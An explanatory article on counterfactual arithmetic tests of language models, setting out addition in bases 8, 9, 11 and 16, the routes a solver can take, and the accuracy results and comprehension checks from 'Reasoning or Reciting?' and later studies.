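# Arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases as a test of whether language models have a general method of addition

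## Addition in other number bases and the reasoning behind the test

Arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases tests whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned a general method of addition. A researcher gives a model addition problems in base 10, the everyday number system, and then problems of the same size in another base, usually 8, 9, 11 or 16. The gap is the model's accuracy in base 10 minus its accuracy in the other base. The method of addition taught in school works in every base, so a model that has fully learned it should have little or no gap. A large gap suggests that the model's success in base 10 comes partly from something else, most obviously the enormous number of base-10 sums in its training text.

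In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed the form of the test that later studies adopted. In some cases, the models' accuracy fell from near-perfect in base 10 to near zero in other bases. The title names two explanations for a correct answer. A model reasons, in this sense, if it applies a general procedure that takes the base as an input and works the same way for any base. It recites if it gives stored answers or uses steps tied to base 10.

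### Place value and column addition

In a positional number system, a digit's value depends on its place. The base is the number of distinct digits, and it sets the value of each place. The places are worth 1, 10, 100 and so on in base 10, and 1, 9, 81 and so on in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. The numeral 27 means two tens and seven ones in base 10, but two nines and seven ones, or twenty-five, in base 9. A numeral does not show its base, so a problem has to state it.

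In every base, the numeral 10 stands for the base itself. Counting in base 9 therefore runs 7, 8, 10, 11, and the number after 18 is 20. Bases larger than ten need extra symbols. Base 11 uses the letter A for ten, and base 16, or hexadecimal, uses A to F for ten to fifteen.

In column addition, the method taught in school, you write one number under the other and add the digits in each column, working from right to left. If a column's total is less than the base, you write it down. Otherwise, you subtract the base, write down what remains, and carry a 1 to the next column, where you add it to that column's digits. A carry out of the last column becomes a new leading digit. The carry never exceeds 1 because the largest possible column total in base b is (b − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = 2b − 1, which is less than twice the base.

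The only number in these instructions that changes from base to base is the value at which a column overflows. In the conference version of *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the test with 27 + 62, which has a different answer in each of three bases. The last row shows 59 + 37 worked in base 11, a problem from one of their prompts.

| Sum | Base | Units column | Next column | Answer |
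|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 62 | 10 | 7 + 2 is nine; write 9 | 2 + 6 is eight; write 8 | 89 |
| 27 + 62 | 9 | nine is one nine and 0; write 0, carry 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 is nine; write 0, carry 1 | 100 |
| 27 + 62 | 8 | nine is one eight and 1; write 1, carry 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 is nine; write 1, carry 1 | 111 |
| 59 + 37 | 11 | sixteen is one eleven and 5; write 5, carry 1 | 5 + 3 + 1 is nine; write 9 | 95 |

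The sum 27 + 62 has no carries in base 10, but both columns carry in bases 8 and 9. In base 9, the second column carries only because of the 1 carried from the units, since 2 + 6 is eight, one short of the base. A solver who omits the first carry therefore misses the second too, and gets 80 instead of 100.

### Four ways to reach an answer in base 9

A solver can get the correct answer of 100 in at least four ways, so the answer alone does not show which method the solver used. The methods differ in how much they depend on base 10.

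Column addition with the base as an input is the clearest example of a general procedure for addition. It still relies on memory, since anyone who adds in columns has to know, or work out, the sums of single digits. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) contains prompts that show both the procedure and the digit sums. One adds EC + DD in base 16. The first step is C + D = 19 (twelve and thirteen are twenty-five, or one sixteen and nine), so 9 goes into the answer and 1 is carried. The next is E + D + 1 = 1C, and the result is 1C9. The rule for carries is the same as in base 10, but few people have learned the digit sums for base 16, so a solver could know the procedure perfectly and still get C + D wrong.

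One can also add the digits in each column in base 10 and convert the result to the other base. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), a study of prompts whose examples contain irrelevant or wrong steps, includes a worked example of the base-9 sum 47 + 58 that starts with 7 + 8 = 15 in base 10. Fifteen is one nine and six, so the units digit is 6 and the carry is 1. Then 4 + 5 + 1 is ten, or one nine and one, so the answer is 116. Most people who know only the decimal tables would probably do it this way.

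In the conversion route, the solver does the addition in base 10. The solver converts 27 to 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 to 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, adds them to get 81, and converts the sum back to base 9, where it is written 100 (one eighty-one, no nines and no ones). Converting back is the laborious part, because it takes repeated division. A prompt for base-16 addition in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), a study in which a language model writes and revises prompts, includes this step, converting a sum of 274 to 112 in hexadecimal (one 256, one 16 and two ones).

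Models sometimes write out both methods. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) prints an answer to 66 + 50 in base 7 from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model from early 2025. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The output begins with the question of whether to convert the numbers or add them directly. The model first converts them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the sum back to 146 in base 7. It then adds the columns in base 7, gets 146 again, and writes that the results agree.

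A solver using the correction route adds as though the numbers were in base 10 and then corrects the result. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the decimal sum is 89. The solver then adds 1 for the carry out of the units column and 10 for the carry out of the next, which gives 100. Another prompt in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* contains the simplest case, a reminder that 16 + 24 in base 9 is 41, not 40. The decimal sum is 40, and the correction for the single carry adds 1.

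Last, a solver could have a stored table of answers for base 9, with 27 + 62 = 100 as one entry. Base 9 has 72 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 88, so a table for sums of two-digit numbers has 72 × 72 = 5,184 entries if 27 + 62 and 62 + 27 count separately. This table would not cover sums of three-digit numbers or sums in base 11. Column addition in base 9 needs only the 81 sums of single digits and the rule for carries, and it works for numbers of any length.

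Mistakes in these methods tend to produce different wrong answers. Someone who converts 27 + 62 from base 9 to base 10 and forgets to convert back will answer 81. Someone who uses the correction method but makes no correction will answer 89, and someone who corrects only the units column will answer 90. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of the method used, since a solver who ignored the base would also answer 89.

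### The correction formula

The correction route rests on an exact identity. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Let aₖ and dₖ be the two digits in column k, and let cₖ be 1 if that column carries in base b and 0 if it does not. The digit that column addition puts in column k is then

aₖ + dₖ + cₖ₋₁ − b·cₖ

where cₖ₋₁ is the carry arriving from the right (for the units column there is none). Now read the finished answer as if it were an ordinary decimal numeral, so that a digit in column k counts for 10ᵏ. Each carry has two effects on this reading. It removes b from column k, a loss of b·10ᵏ, and it adds 1 to column k + 1, a gain of 10ᵏ⁺¹, which is 10·10ᵏ. The net effect of one carry is (10 − b)·10ᵏ. Adding up over all the columns gives

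answer read as decimal = decimal sum + (10 − b) × (c₀ + 10·c₁ + 100·c₂ + …)

In base 9, both columns of 27 + 62 carry, so the correction to the base-10 sum of 89 is 1 × (1 + 10) = 11, and the answer is 89 + 11 = 100. Both columns also carry in base 8, where the correction is 2 × (1 + 10) = 22 and the answer is 89 + 22 = 111. Above base 10, the correction is negative. In base 11, only the units column of 59 + 37 carries, so the correction to the base-10 sum of 96 is −1, and the answer is 95.

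The formula holds as long as no letter digits occur. In base 11, for example, 5 + 5 is the single digit A, which is not a decimal digit. The formula uses the carries of base b, which may differ from those in base 10, as 27 + 62 shows. A solver using the formula can take the decimal sum from memory, but still has to work out which columns would overflow in base b, and that requires real knowledge of the base.

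Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, describe a procedure of this kind for base 8, as one algorithm that a model might follow. They distinguish three cases. In 60 + 16 nothing carries, and 76 is right in both bases. In 13 + 35 the decimal sum is 48 and the base-8 answer is 50, so both digits change. In 25 + 16 the decimal 41 becomes 43, so only the units digit changes. Under the formula, the last two cases are the same operation, since both add 2 to the decimal sum; in 13 + 35 that addition also carries into the tens. Their procedure corrects only for a carry out of the units column, which is enough when the answer has two digits. For 27 + 62 it would give 91 instead of 111, because it leaves out the 20 that the second carry requires.

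Ye and colleagues also mention an earlier suggestion that models, after seeing solved base-8 examples, may use a cruder shortcut and add 22 to the decimal sum every time. This is correct when both columns carry. For 13 + 35, where only one column carries, it gives 70 instead of 50. A model using this shortcut can still score well on a set of problems in which most sums carry twice, which is one reason to look at individual answers as well as averages.

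If no column carries and no letter digits arise, the answer is written the same way as in base 10, so a model could ignore the base and still be right. Wu and colleagues therefore used only sums whose answer differs from the one in base 10. In bases 8 and 9, these are exactly the sums with at least one carry.

### The argument from the gap

With the routes laid out, the reasoning behind the test fits into two premises and a conclusion.

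1. A model whose addition rests on a general procedure does about equally well in every base.
2. The model does much worse outside base 10.
3. So its success in base 10 rests at least partly on something tied to base 10.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that someone who is really good at adding should be good at it in any base. MIT News' *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* compares this to the way calculators and computers behave. Premise 2 has to be tested by measurement, and it can be true of one model and false of another. The conclusion includes the words "at least partly" because a model that solves a fair share of base-9 sums, but fewer than in base 10, evidently has some skill that carries over. Wu and colleagues accordingly say that one model can both reason and recite, in varying proportions.

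Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would form the abstract concept of addition from its many base-10 examples and could then use it under other conditions. The test measures how far a model falls short of that ideal. This is their answer to the possible objection that the gap is trivial because any learner does best on what it has seen most. They grant that their results resemble the familiar difference between performance on training data and on new data, and they do not claim that a model that adds only in base 10 would be useless.

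Wu and colleagues also put the idea in a general form, which covers ten tasks besides arithmetic, including chess openings and the fingering of guitar chords. A task is a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w, the set of conditions assumed in the task. In arithmetic, f is addition, x is a problem such as 27 + 62, and w includes the base, so y is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. An ordinary test of a model keeps w fixed and tries new inputs x, but models learn from text scraped off the web, which may already contain the test problems and their answers. Wu and colleagues instead keep f and change w.

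The default condition is the usual form of a task, here addition in base 10, and the counterfactual condition is the same task under a changed rule, here addition in another base. The word "counterfactual" may mislead, because it is true that 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9. The other base only has to be less common than base 10, not new to the model. Wu and colleagues say that base-9 addition "is not a novel concept" and that they don't try to guarantee its absence from the training text. Because a model may have seen some of the base-9 answers before, the gap in performance between the default and counterfactual conditions could be larger than measured if the counterfactual conditions were completely new to it.

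Conversion and correction are hard to classify as either general procedure or recitation. Both give right answers in every base if the solver makes no mistakes, but they rely on adding in base 10 and take more steps in base 9 than a plain sum takes in base 10. Wu and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for one of their musical tasks, in which a model has to name a given note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician may recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it, so low accuracy could come from the extra step. They add, however, that nothing forces a model to use two steps, and that relying on them may itself be a sign of having learned the melody too narrowly. One could likewise say that a model that can add in base 9 only by going through base 10 has knowledge of addition that is still tied to one base, even though its method works.

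The inference also depends on three assumptions. One is that the sums are equally hard in every base, apart from the model's familiarity with them. If base-9 sums were harder in themselves, a model with a general procedure might still score lower on them. Wu and colleagues state this assumption in their formal account and concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

The test also assumes that the model has understood the instruction. The prompts state the base and list its digits, but a model could overlook this and add in base 10. The test therefore includes a comprehension check, a simpler question whose answer depends on the base, such as which number follows 11A in base 11 (it is 120). A model that answers such questions correctly has at least identified which base to use.

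The argument also assumes that a model with a general procedure will carry it out without mistakes. The base-7 problem 66 + 50 shows how this can fail. The answer that twice reached 146 began with "Okay", a word Nguyen and colleagues had supplied. They also print an answer from the same model without that opening. There the model adds 6 and 0 to get 6, adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, and correctly splits eleven into one seven and a remainder of 4, which means writing 4 and carrying 1. It then gives the result as 116 instead of 146.

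## The original experiment: two-digit sums in five bases

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave addition problems in five bases to four language models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google. The OpenAI models were the March 2023 versions. Google had not released its largest PaLM-2 model, so the researchers used the second largest. None of the four was a reasoning model, and the companies have since replaced them all, so the scores do not describe current models.

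Wu and colleagues had no information about the models' size, design or training text, so they could not count the base-9 sums each model had been trained on. In preliminary runs they also tried openly available models, but these followed instructions so poorly that their output often contained no recognisable answer.

Every problem was a sum of two two-digit numbers. Two-digit addition was the simplest arithmetic task in OpenAI's 2020 tests of GPT-3, which solved nearly all of those problems. Newer models were therefore likely to find it easy in base 10, so any difficulty in another base would stand out.

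Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 sums at random for each of the bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common, while bases 9 and 11 are rarer but closer to 10. Each base had its own set, so a model's base-9 and base-10 scores come from different problems. With 1,000 problems per set, random sampling is unlikely to shift a score by more than about three percentage points.

### The prompts

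All the prompts had the same wording apart from the base, its digits and the two numbers. They opened with "You are a mathematician." The base-11 version continued "Assuming that all numbers are in base-11 where the digits are", followed by the digits 0123456789A and a question such as what 59 + 37 is. The last instruction was to end the response with the result in a "boxed" command, which frames a formula in mathematical typesetting. The researchers chose this format because the models already tended to use it without being asked.

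The base-10 prompt, which Wu and colleagues show in the slides of a talk, also named its base and listed its ten digits. Otherwise, the models might have done worse in the unusual bases just because those prompts were longer or stranger.

The researchers gave each model the sums twice. In one run, they asked only for the result, though the model could still write out its working first. In the other, they added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither prompt included solved examples.

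The researchers also set the models' temperature to 0. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. The temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable piece, so each score is based on a single answer per sum.

### The filter

For bases other than 10, Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answers differ from their base-10 answers, so the same sum can be kept in one base and dropped in another.

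| Sum | Answer in base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 62 | 89 | 111, passes | 100, passes | 89, fails | 89, fails |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50, passes | 48, fails | 48, fails | 48, fails |
| 27 + 56 | 83 | 105, passes | 84, passes | 82, passes | 7D, passes |

In base 11, 27 + 62 is 89, just as in base 10, because neither column reaches ten. The filter therefore removes the sum. More generally, a sum written with the digits 0 to 9 passes the filter in base 11 or 16 exactly when it has a carry in base 10, because the answers differ only when some column reaches ten.

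About 24% of all sums of two-digit numbers in base 9 have no carry, and a model that treated every problem as a base-10 sum would get all of these right. The filter removes these sums, so such a model would score zero.

Wu and colleagues did not filter the base-10 set, so it still contains sums without carries. The filter may therefore also have made the problems in the other bases harder.

### Accuracy in the five bases

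The appendix of the paper gives the percentage of correct answers for each model and base.

| Model | Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | direct | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | direct | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
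| Claude 1.3 | direct | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| PaLM-2 | direct | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-2 | step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

With the direct prompt, GPT-4 solved all 1,000 sums in base 10 but only 234 of the 1,000 in base 9, its largest drop in any base. Its smallest drop was in base 8, where its accuracy was 17.7 percentage points lower than in base 10.

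The other three models' scores dropped much further outside base 10. The best was Claude's 32.4% in base 16, and most were below 10%. Claude gave 998 correct answers in base 10 and two in base 9. Step-by-step prompting did not raise any model's scores in the other bases to its base 10 level, and Claude and PaLM-2 lost most of their few correct answers in those bases.

An ordinary test of addition, in base 10, would not have shown how much the models differ. In base 10 with the direct prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 100.0% and PaLM-2 scored 98.7%. In base 8, GPT-4 scored 82.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 8.3%.

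### GPT-4's correct answers outside base 10

Because of the filter, GPT-4 could not have got any of its 234 correct answers in base 9 by giving the base-10 result. Guessing doesn't explain them either, since no single number is the answer to more than about 2% of the sums. The model must therefore have taken some account of the base.

This does not show that GPT-4 could tell which columns carry. By the correction formula, the base-9 answer is the decimal sum plus 1, 10 or 11, depending on which columns carry. Of all pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers that pass the filter, 19% need a correction of 1, 41% need 10, and 39% need 11. A solver who added 11 to every decimal sum, without looking at the columns, would score about 39%, well above GPT-4's 23.4% with the direct prompt and about equal to its 38.6% with written steps.

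In base 8, the possible corrections are 2, 20 and 22. By the same calculation, using the best of them every time would score about 42%. GPT-4 scored 82.3%, nearly twice as much, so it must either have worked out the carries in many of the sums or have memorized many of the answers. A complete table of the sums of two-digit numbers in base 8 has 3,136 entries, so a large model could conceivably have stored a good part of it.

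### The comprehension check

Wu and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model overlooks the stated base, but not necessarily as a failure to add in base 9. To distinguish the two failures, they gave each model a comprehension check of 200 questions in each base. Each question described the base and its digits with the same sentence used in the addition prompts, and the model then had to give the number that follows a given one.

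Half of the questions used the 100 smallest numbers that end in the highest digit of the base, which is 8 in base 9. Adding 1 to any of these requires a carry. The other half used 100 numbers that end in 0, where adding 1 requires no carry. Together, the two halves tested whether a model carried only when it should. The prompt also included an instruction to count through the few preceding numbers and continue the sequence.

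These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

A model can score 50% while ignoring the base, so that score does not necessarily show partial understanding. Suppose a model always counts in base 10. When asked in base 9 what follows 18, it answers 19 instead of 20, and it makes the same mistake with every number that ends in 8. When asked what follows 20, it answers 21, which is right in both bases, and it is also right for every other number that ends in 0. It therefore gets 100 of the 200 questions right.

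In base 9, Claude answered 95 questions correctly and PaLM-2 answered 107, about what one would expect from models that ignored the base. This doesn't prove that they ignored it, because other mistakes could also lead to a score near 50%. A model that always carried, for instance, would get the numbers ending in 8 right and those ending in 0 wrong. But the scores give no reason to think that Claude and PaLM-2 understood which base was in use, so their failures at base-9 addition are weak evidence about whether they had a general procedure.

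GPT-4's score of 90% on the base-9 check means it answered 180 of 200 questions correctly. At most 100 of those correct answers can come from numbers ending in 0, so at least 80 come from numbers ending in 8. GPT-4 therefore carried correctly in at least 80% of the cases that required it. If it had understood the base equally often in the addition problems and added as reliably as in base 10, it would have scored at least about 80% on them, but it scored 23.4%. By this estimate, misunderstanding the base accounts for at most 20 points of the 76.6-point gap. In base 16, GPT-4 made no mistakes in the check but still got 37% of the sums wrong.

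This estimate assumes that GPT-4 understood the base as often in the addition problems as in the check. It may have done so less often, because counting through the preceding numbers could have helped it recognize the base in the check, and the direct addition prompt included no such step. Even with step-by-step prompting, however, GPT-4 solved only 38.6% of the base-9 sums.

Some of the weaker models' results also hold up after the check. GPT-3.5 answered 96.5% of the base-8 check questions correctly, so it must have carried correctly at least 93% of the time when a carry was needed, but it solved only 8.3% of the base-8 sums. PaLM-2 answered 93.5% of the base-16 check questions correctly and solved 23.4% of the base-16 sums. These two results are better examples of a model that knows a base but cannot add in it than Claude's fall from 99.8% to 0.2%, the largest in the table.

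Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low check score makes a gap harder to interpret. But they argue that many gaps are so large, with some scores falling from near-perfect to near zero, that they still strongly suggest a method tied to base 10. This argument is weak for the arithmetic task. Because of the filter, a model that added perfectly in any base but never noticed which base the prompt named would score 100% in base 10 and 0% in every other base. The size of a gap is therefore no evidence that the model understood which base to use.

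They also argue that a model which passes the check in base 10 but fails it in base 9 has overfitted to base 10, meaning that it has learned its training examples so closely that it works poorly on anything else. This may well be true of Claude and PaLM-2, but it concerns counting, or following an instruction about counting. It doesn't show how the two models would add if they had understood the base.

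### From counting to adding

Naming the next number may not show enough understanding to add. Wu and colleagues describe the check only as a test of "surface understanding", and they say that they relied on intuition to find a question simpler than the task itself.

A solver can pass the check while knowing less than addition requires. The prompt gives the digits, so the solver can see that 8 is the last one in base 9. It then needs to know only that after the last digit, a column returns to 0 and the next column goes up by one, as on a car's mileage counter. It doesn't need to know that the 2 in 27 stands for two nines.

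The check also involves only the simplest kind of carry, in which a column goes one step past its highest digit and returns to 0. Adding two numbers can take a column further than that. To add 7 and 6 in base 9, for example, a solver has to find that the total is thirteen, then write 4 and carry 1.

On the other hand, many of the numbers in the check are longer than those in the sums. In base 9, the 100 smallest numbers that end in 8 run from 8 to 1208, and all but nine have at least three digits. Eleven end in 88, so the carry out of the units column causes another in the next column. For example, the number after 188 is 200.

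In principle, a solver that can reliably name the next number in base 9 and knows the school method of column addition can also add in base 9, because it can find any digit sum by counting. For example, to add 27 + 62, the solver starts with the units column, where it counts two steps from 7, to 8 and then 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, it counts six steps from 2 to 8, then one more for the carry, which gives 10. The answer is 100. No column needs more than nine steps, but the solver must have room to do the counting.

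GPT-4's check scores show that it usually used the right base and could do the counting that a slow but general method of addition could be built on. They don't show that it could recall the digit sums of base 9. Part of the gap between its base-10 and base-9 accuracy could come from having to work these sums out, when it could recall the base-10 ones.

### The conclusion Wu and colleagues drew

The conclusion extends beyond addition. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 also did worse under changed rules in ten other tasks. Two were running and writing Python programs with list positions numbered from 1. In the other eight, GPT-4 had to find the subject and verb in sentences with an altered word order, reason from premises that contradict common sense, locate objects when the compass directions had changed, draw objects upside down or rotated, give chord fingerings for retuned guitars and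 ukuleles, name notes of melodies in unusual keys, judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped, and play the card game SET with a changed rule.

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues write that current language models "may possess abstract task-solving skills to an extent" but "often also rely on narrow, non-transferable procedures". At the end of the paper, they attribute the gap to "overfitting to the default task variants" and advise researchers to distinguish a model's score on a familiar task from its abstract ability to do that kind of task.

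Wu and colleagues write that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum", so they do not claim that the models only recite. Their evidence is that scores under default and counterfactual conditions tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that both draw on some of the same skill. The two-digit sums alone could hardly show this pattern, because all four models scored almost 100% in base 10 with the direct prompt. For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues relied on GPT-4's results with longer numbers.

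Wu and colleagues state the conclusion more strongly in the slides, where they say that much of the models' observed performance comes from overfitting to, or reciting, the default version of a task. They also contrast a general procedure with a set of separate procedures that each work in only one base.

GPT-4's scores fit the idea of separate procedures better than that of a single one. Bases 8 and 9 are adjacent and neither uses letters as digits, so a single procedure should work about equally well in both. With the direct prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models do better in base 8 because it is more common.

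If GPT-4 was reciting in base 10, the experiment can't show whether it recalled stored answers or followed steps specific to that base. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers in base 10, counting different orders separately, so a large model could conceivably have stored them all. The slides mention direct memorization of individual problems only as a possibility.

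## Effects of how common the base is, of written steps and of worked examples

Wu and colleagues looked for the source of the gap by comparing the four unusual bases. They also tested whether GPT-4 did better when it wrote out its steps or saw solved examples first.

### Common bases and close bases

A model could do better in a base because the base is common or because it is close to 10, and the four unusual bases help separate these explanations. Bases 8 and 16 are common, appearing in file permissions and memory addresses, while bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10. A model that adapted its base-10 addition to similar bases should do best in bases 9 and 11, whereas one that relied on what it had read should do best in bases 8 and 16.

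The models scored higher in more common bases. The fairest comparisons are between bases 8 and 9, which use only ordinary digits, and between bases 16 and 11, which both need letters. The more common base had the higher score in all sixteen of these comparisons, which cover two pairs of bases, four models and two prompts. Some differences are small enough to be chance, such as PaLM-2's 1.1% in base 8 and 0.6% in base 9 with written steps. Others are very large, such as Claude's 32.4% in base 16 and 6.6% in base 11 with the direct prompt.

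The pattern has one exception, which is between bases from different pairs. With written steps, Claude scored 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11. Its base-11 score was no higher than with the direct prompt (6.6%), but its base-8 score had fallen sharply from 22.3%. The exception is therefore better evidence about the effect of written steps on Claude than about the effect of closeness to 10.

The result for base 16 is more striking given how many new digit sums someone who knows only the base-10 table would have to learn. A sum of two single digits counts as new if it is written differently in base 10 or has no base-10 counterpart. Ignoring the order of the digits, there are 16 such sums in base 8, 20 in base 9, 36 in base 11 and 106 in base 16. All four models did better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 has about three times as many new sums.

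Closeness to the normal tuning did matter in another of Wu and colleagues' tasks, in which a model gives finger positions for guitar chords. With the direct prompt, GPT-4 got 47.5% of the chords right on a normally tuned guitar. It got 18.3% or 11.7% right when one string changed by one note, 7.5% when one string changed by two notes, and 1.7% when two strings changed. How common a tuning is had an effect here too. GPT-4's best score on a retuned guitar, 22.5%, was for drop-D, a popular tuning that lowers the bottom string from E to D. When the same string was raised to F, GPT-4 got 11.7% right.

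### What a model could learn from a common base

Wu and colleagues describe the advantage of common conditions as "a memorization-like effect". But reading a lot of text that uses base 8 or 16 could help a model in several ways, not all of which involve reciting memorized answers.

GPT-4's training data might have included the sums themselves. A model that has memorized that 27 + 62 is 111 in base 8 is reciting, even though the answer doesn't come from base 10. If GPT-4 got its 82.3% this way, the small gap between its base-8 and base-10 scores reflects two memorized tables and not one general method. Memorization is less plausible for base 16, which has 240 two-digit numbers and therefore 57,600 possible sums, about eighteen times as many as base 8.

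A model might instead have learned the digit sums, such as C + D = 19 in base 16. Column addition needs these sums in every base, so knowing them does not count as recitation. If a model lacked only the digit sums of base 9, it would do worse in that base because it was missing facts, not because it lacked a method.

Programmers also often convert between base 16 and base 10, so a model has probably seen many such conversions. This would help it on the conversion route, which is at least partly recitation because it relies on adding in base 10.

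The model may also understand the instruction better when the base is familiar, which is a separate advantage from being able to add. For GPT-4, this advantage is too small to explain the difference between bases 8 and 9, because its comprehension check scores in those two bases were only eight points apart. Understanding could matter more for GPT-3.5, which scored 95.5% on the check in base 16 and 56.0% in base 11.

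All of this assumes that bases 8 and 16 are more common in the training text. The assumption is reasonable, but Wu and colleagues could not check it, and they say only that the difference is "likely" due to the bases' relative abundance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest thing to a later count in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training text researchers can search. They made rarer versions of formulas from school maths problems by lengthening the numbers, turning whole numbers into decimals, or putting the problem in base 2. When OLMo 2 wrote out its steps, it solved 89.8% of the ordinary formulas and 39.3% of the rarer ones.

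This fits the idea that models do better on familiar forms, but it doesn't settle the question about number bases. Li and colleagues report one score for all the rarer versions together, so the effect of base 2 alone is unknown. Numbers are also longer in base 2, which makes them harder to calculate with. The study counted how often particular pieces of text occur near one another, not how often problems occur in each base. It also didn't test bases 8, 9, 11 or 16.

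### The effect of step-by-step prompting

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped GPT-4 in three of the four unusual bases and hurt it in the other. The gap in this table is the difference between GPT-4's score in the unusual base and its base-10 score with the same prompt. Its base-10 score was 100.0% without the phrase and 98.2% with it.

| Base | Direct | Step by step | Gap, direct | Gap, step by step |
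|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 17.7 | 38.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 76.6 | 59.6 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 61.6 | 41.7 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 37.0 | 24.2 |

The gains in bases 9, 11 and 16 suggest that GPT-4 could work out some answers that it couldn't produce directly. If it could only recall stored answers, writing out the steps should not have helped. Writing out the steps also reduced the difference between GPT-4's best and worst scores outside base 10 from 59 points to 35, as one would expect if a written method depends less on the base than a direct answer does.

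The fall in base 8 is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why written steps sometimes lower a score. The phrase may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one and make mistakes by overcomplicating it. Or the model may have memorized which answers go with which problems without being able to derive them, so it makes mistakes when it has to write out the derivation. On this second account, GPT-4 had memorized many base-8 sums and got some of them wrong when it tried to calculate them.

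The weaker models' scores lend this some support. With written steps, PaLM-2's score fell from 98.7% to 82.2% in base 10, where it had certainly seen many sums. Writing out the steps can therefore make a model get familiar sums wrong. Outside base 10, Claude's and PaLM-2's scores fell most in bases 8 and 16, the two common ones, but those were also the bases where they scored highest without written steps.

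But GPT-4 may have switched to a worse method when it wrote out its steps. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* later tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on problems from the same dataset. It found that the models, when asked for written steps without examples, tended to convert the numbers to base 10 and the result back, and it attributes many of the errors to the extra multiplications and divisions. If the March version of GPT-4 did the same in base 8, its direct answers could have come from column addition with digit sums it knew well. The fall in base 8 therefore shows that GPT-4 had a way of getting answers that it didn't use in its written steps, but not that the answers were stored.

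The comparison between the two prompts is also less clear-cut because some of GPT-4's "direct" answers may have included written steps.

Li and colleagues take a less favourable view of written steps, concluding that they increase a model's reliance on memorized patterns. When OLMo 2 answered directly, it solved 33.3% of the ordinary formulas and 11.3% of the rarer ones, a difference of 22 points. With written steps, the difference was 50.5 points. However, the difference without steps could not have exceeded 33.3 points, because the model solved only that share of the ordinary formulas. Measured as a proportion, OLMo 2 did slightly better with steps. Its score on the rarer formulas was 44% of its score on the ordinary ones, up from 34% without steps.

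In one of their base-2 examples, OLMo 2 correctly halved a number to get 10010110, but then converted the result to 180 in base 10 instead of 150.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 up to 16 solved problems before each question. Each example stated the base, gave a sum and worked through it in columns. The example they print for base 11 is 25 + 68. In the units column, "5+8=12", because thirteen is one eleven plus two. This gives a units digit of 2 and a carry of 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 92.

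These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit sums, all with step-by-step prompting.

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

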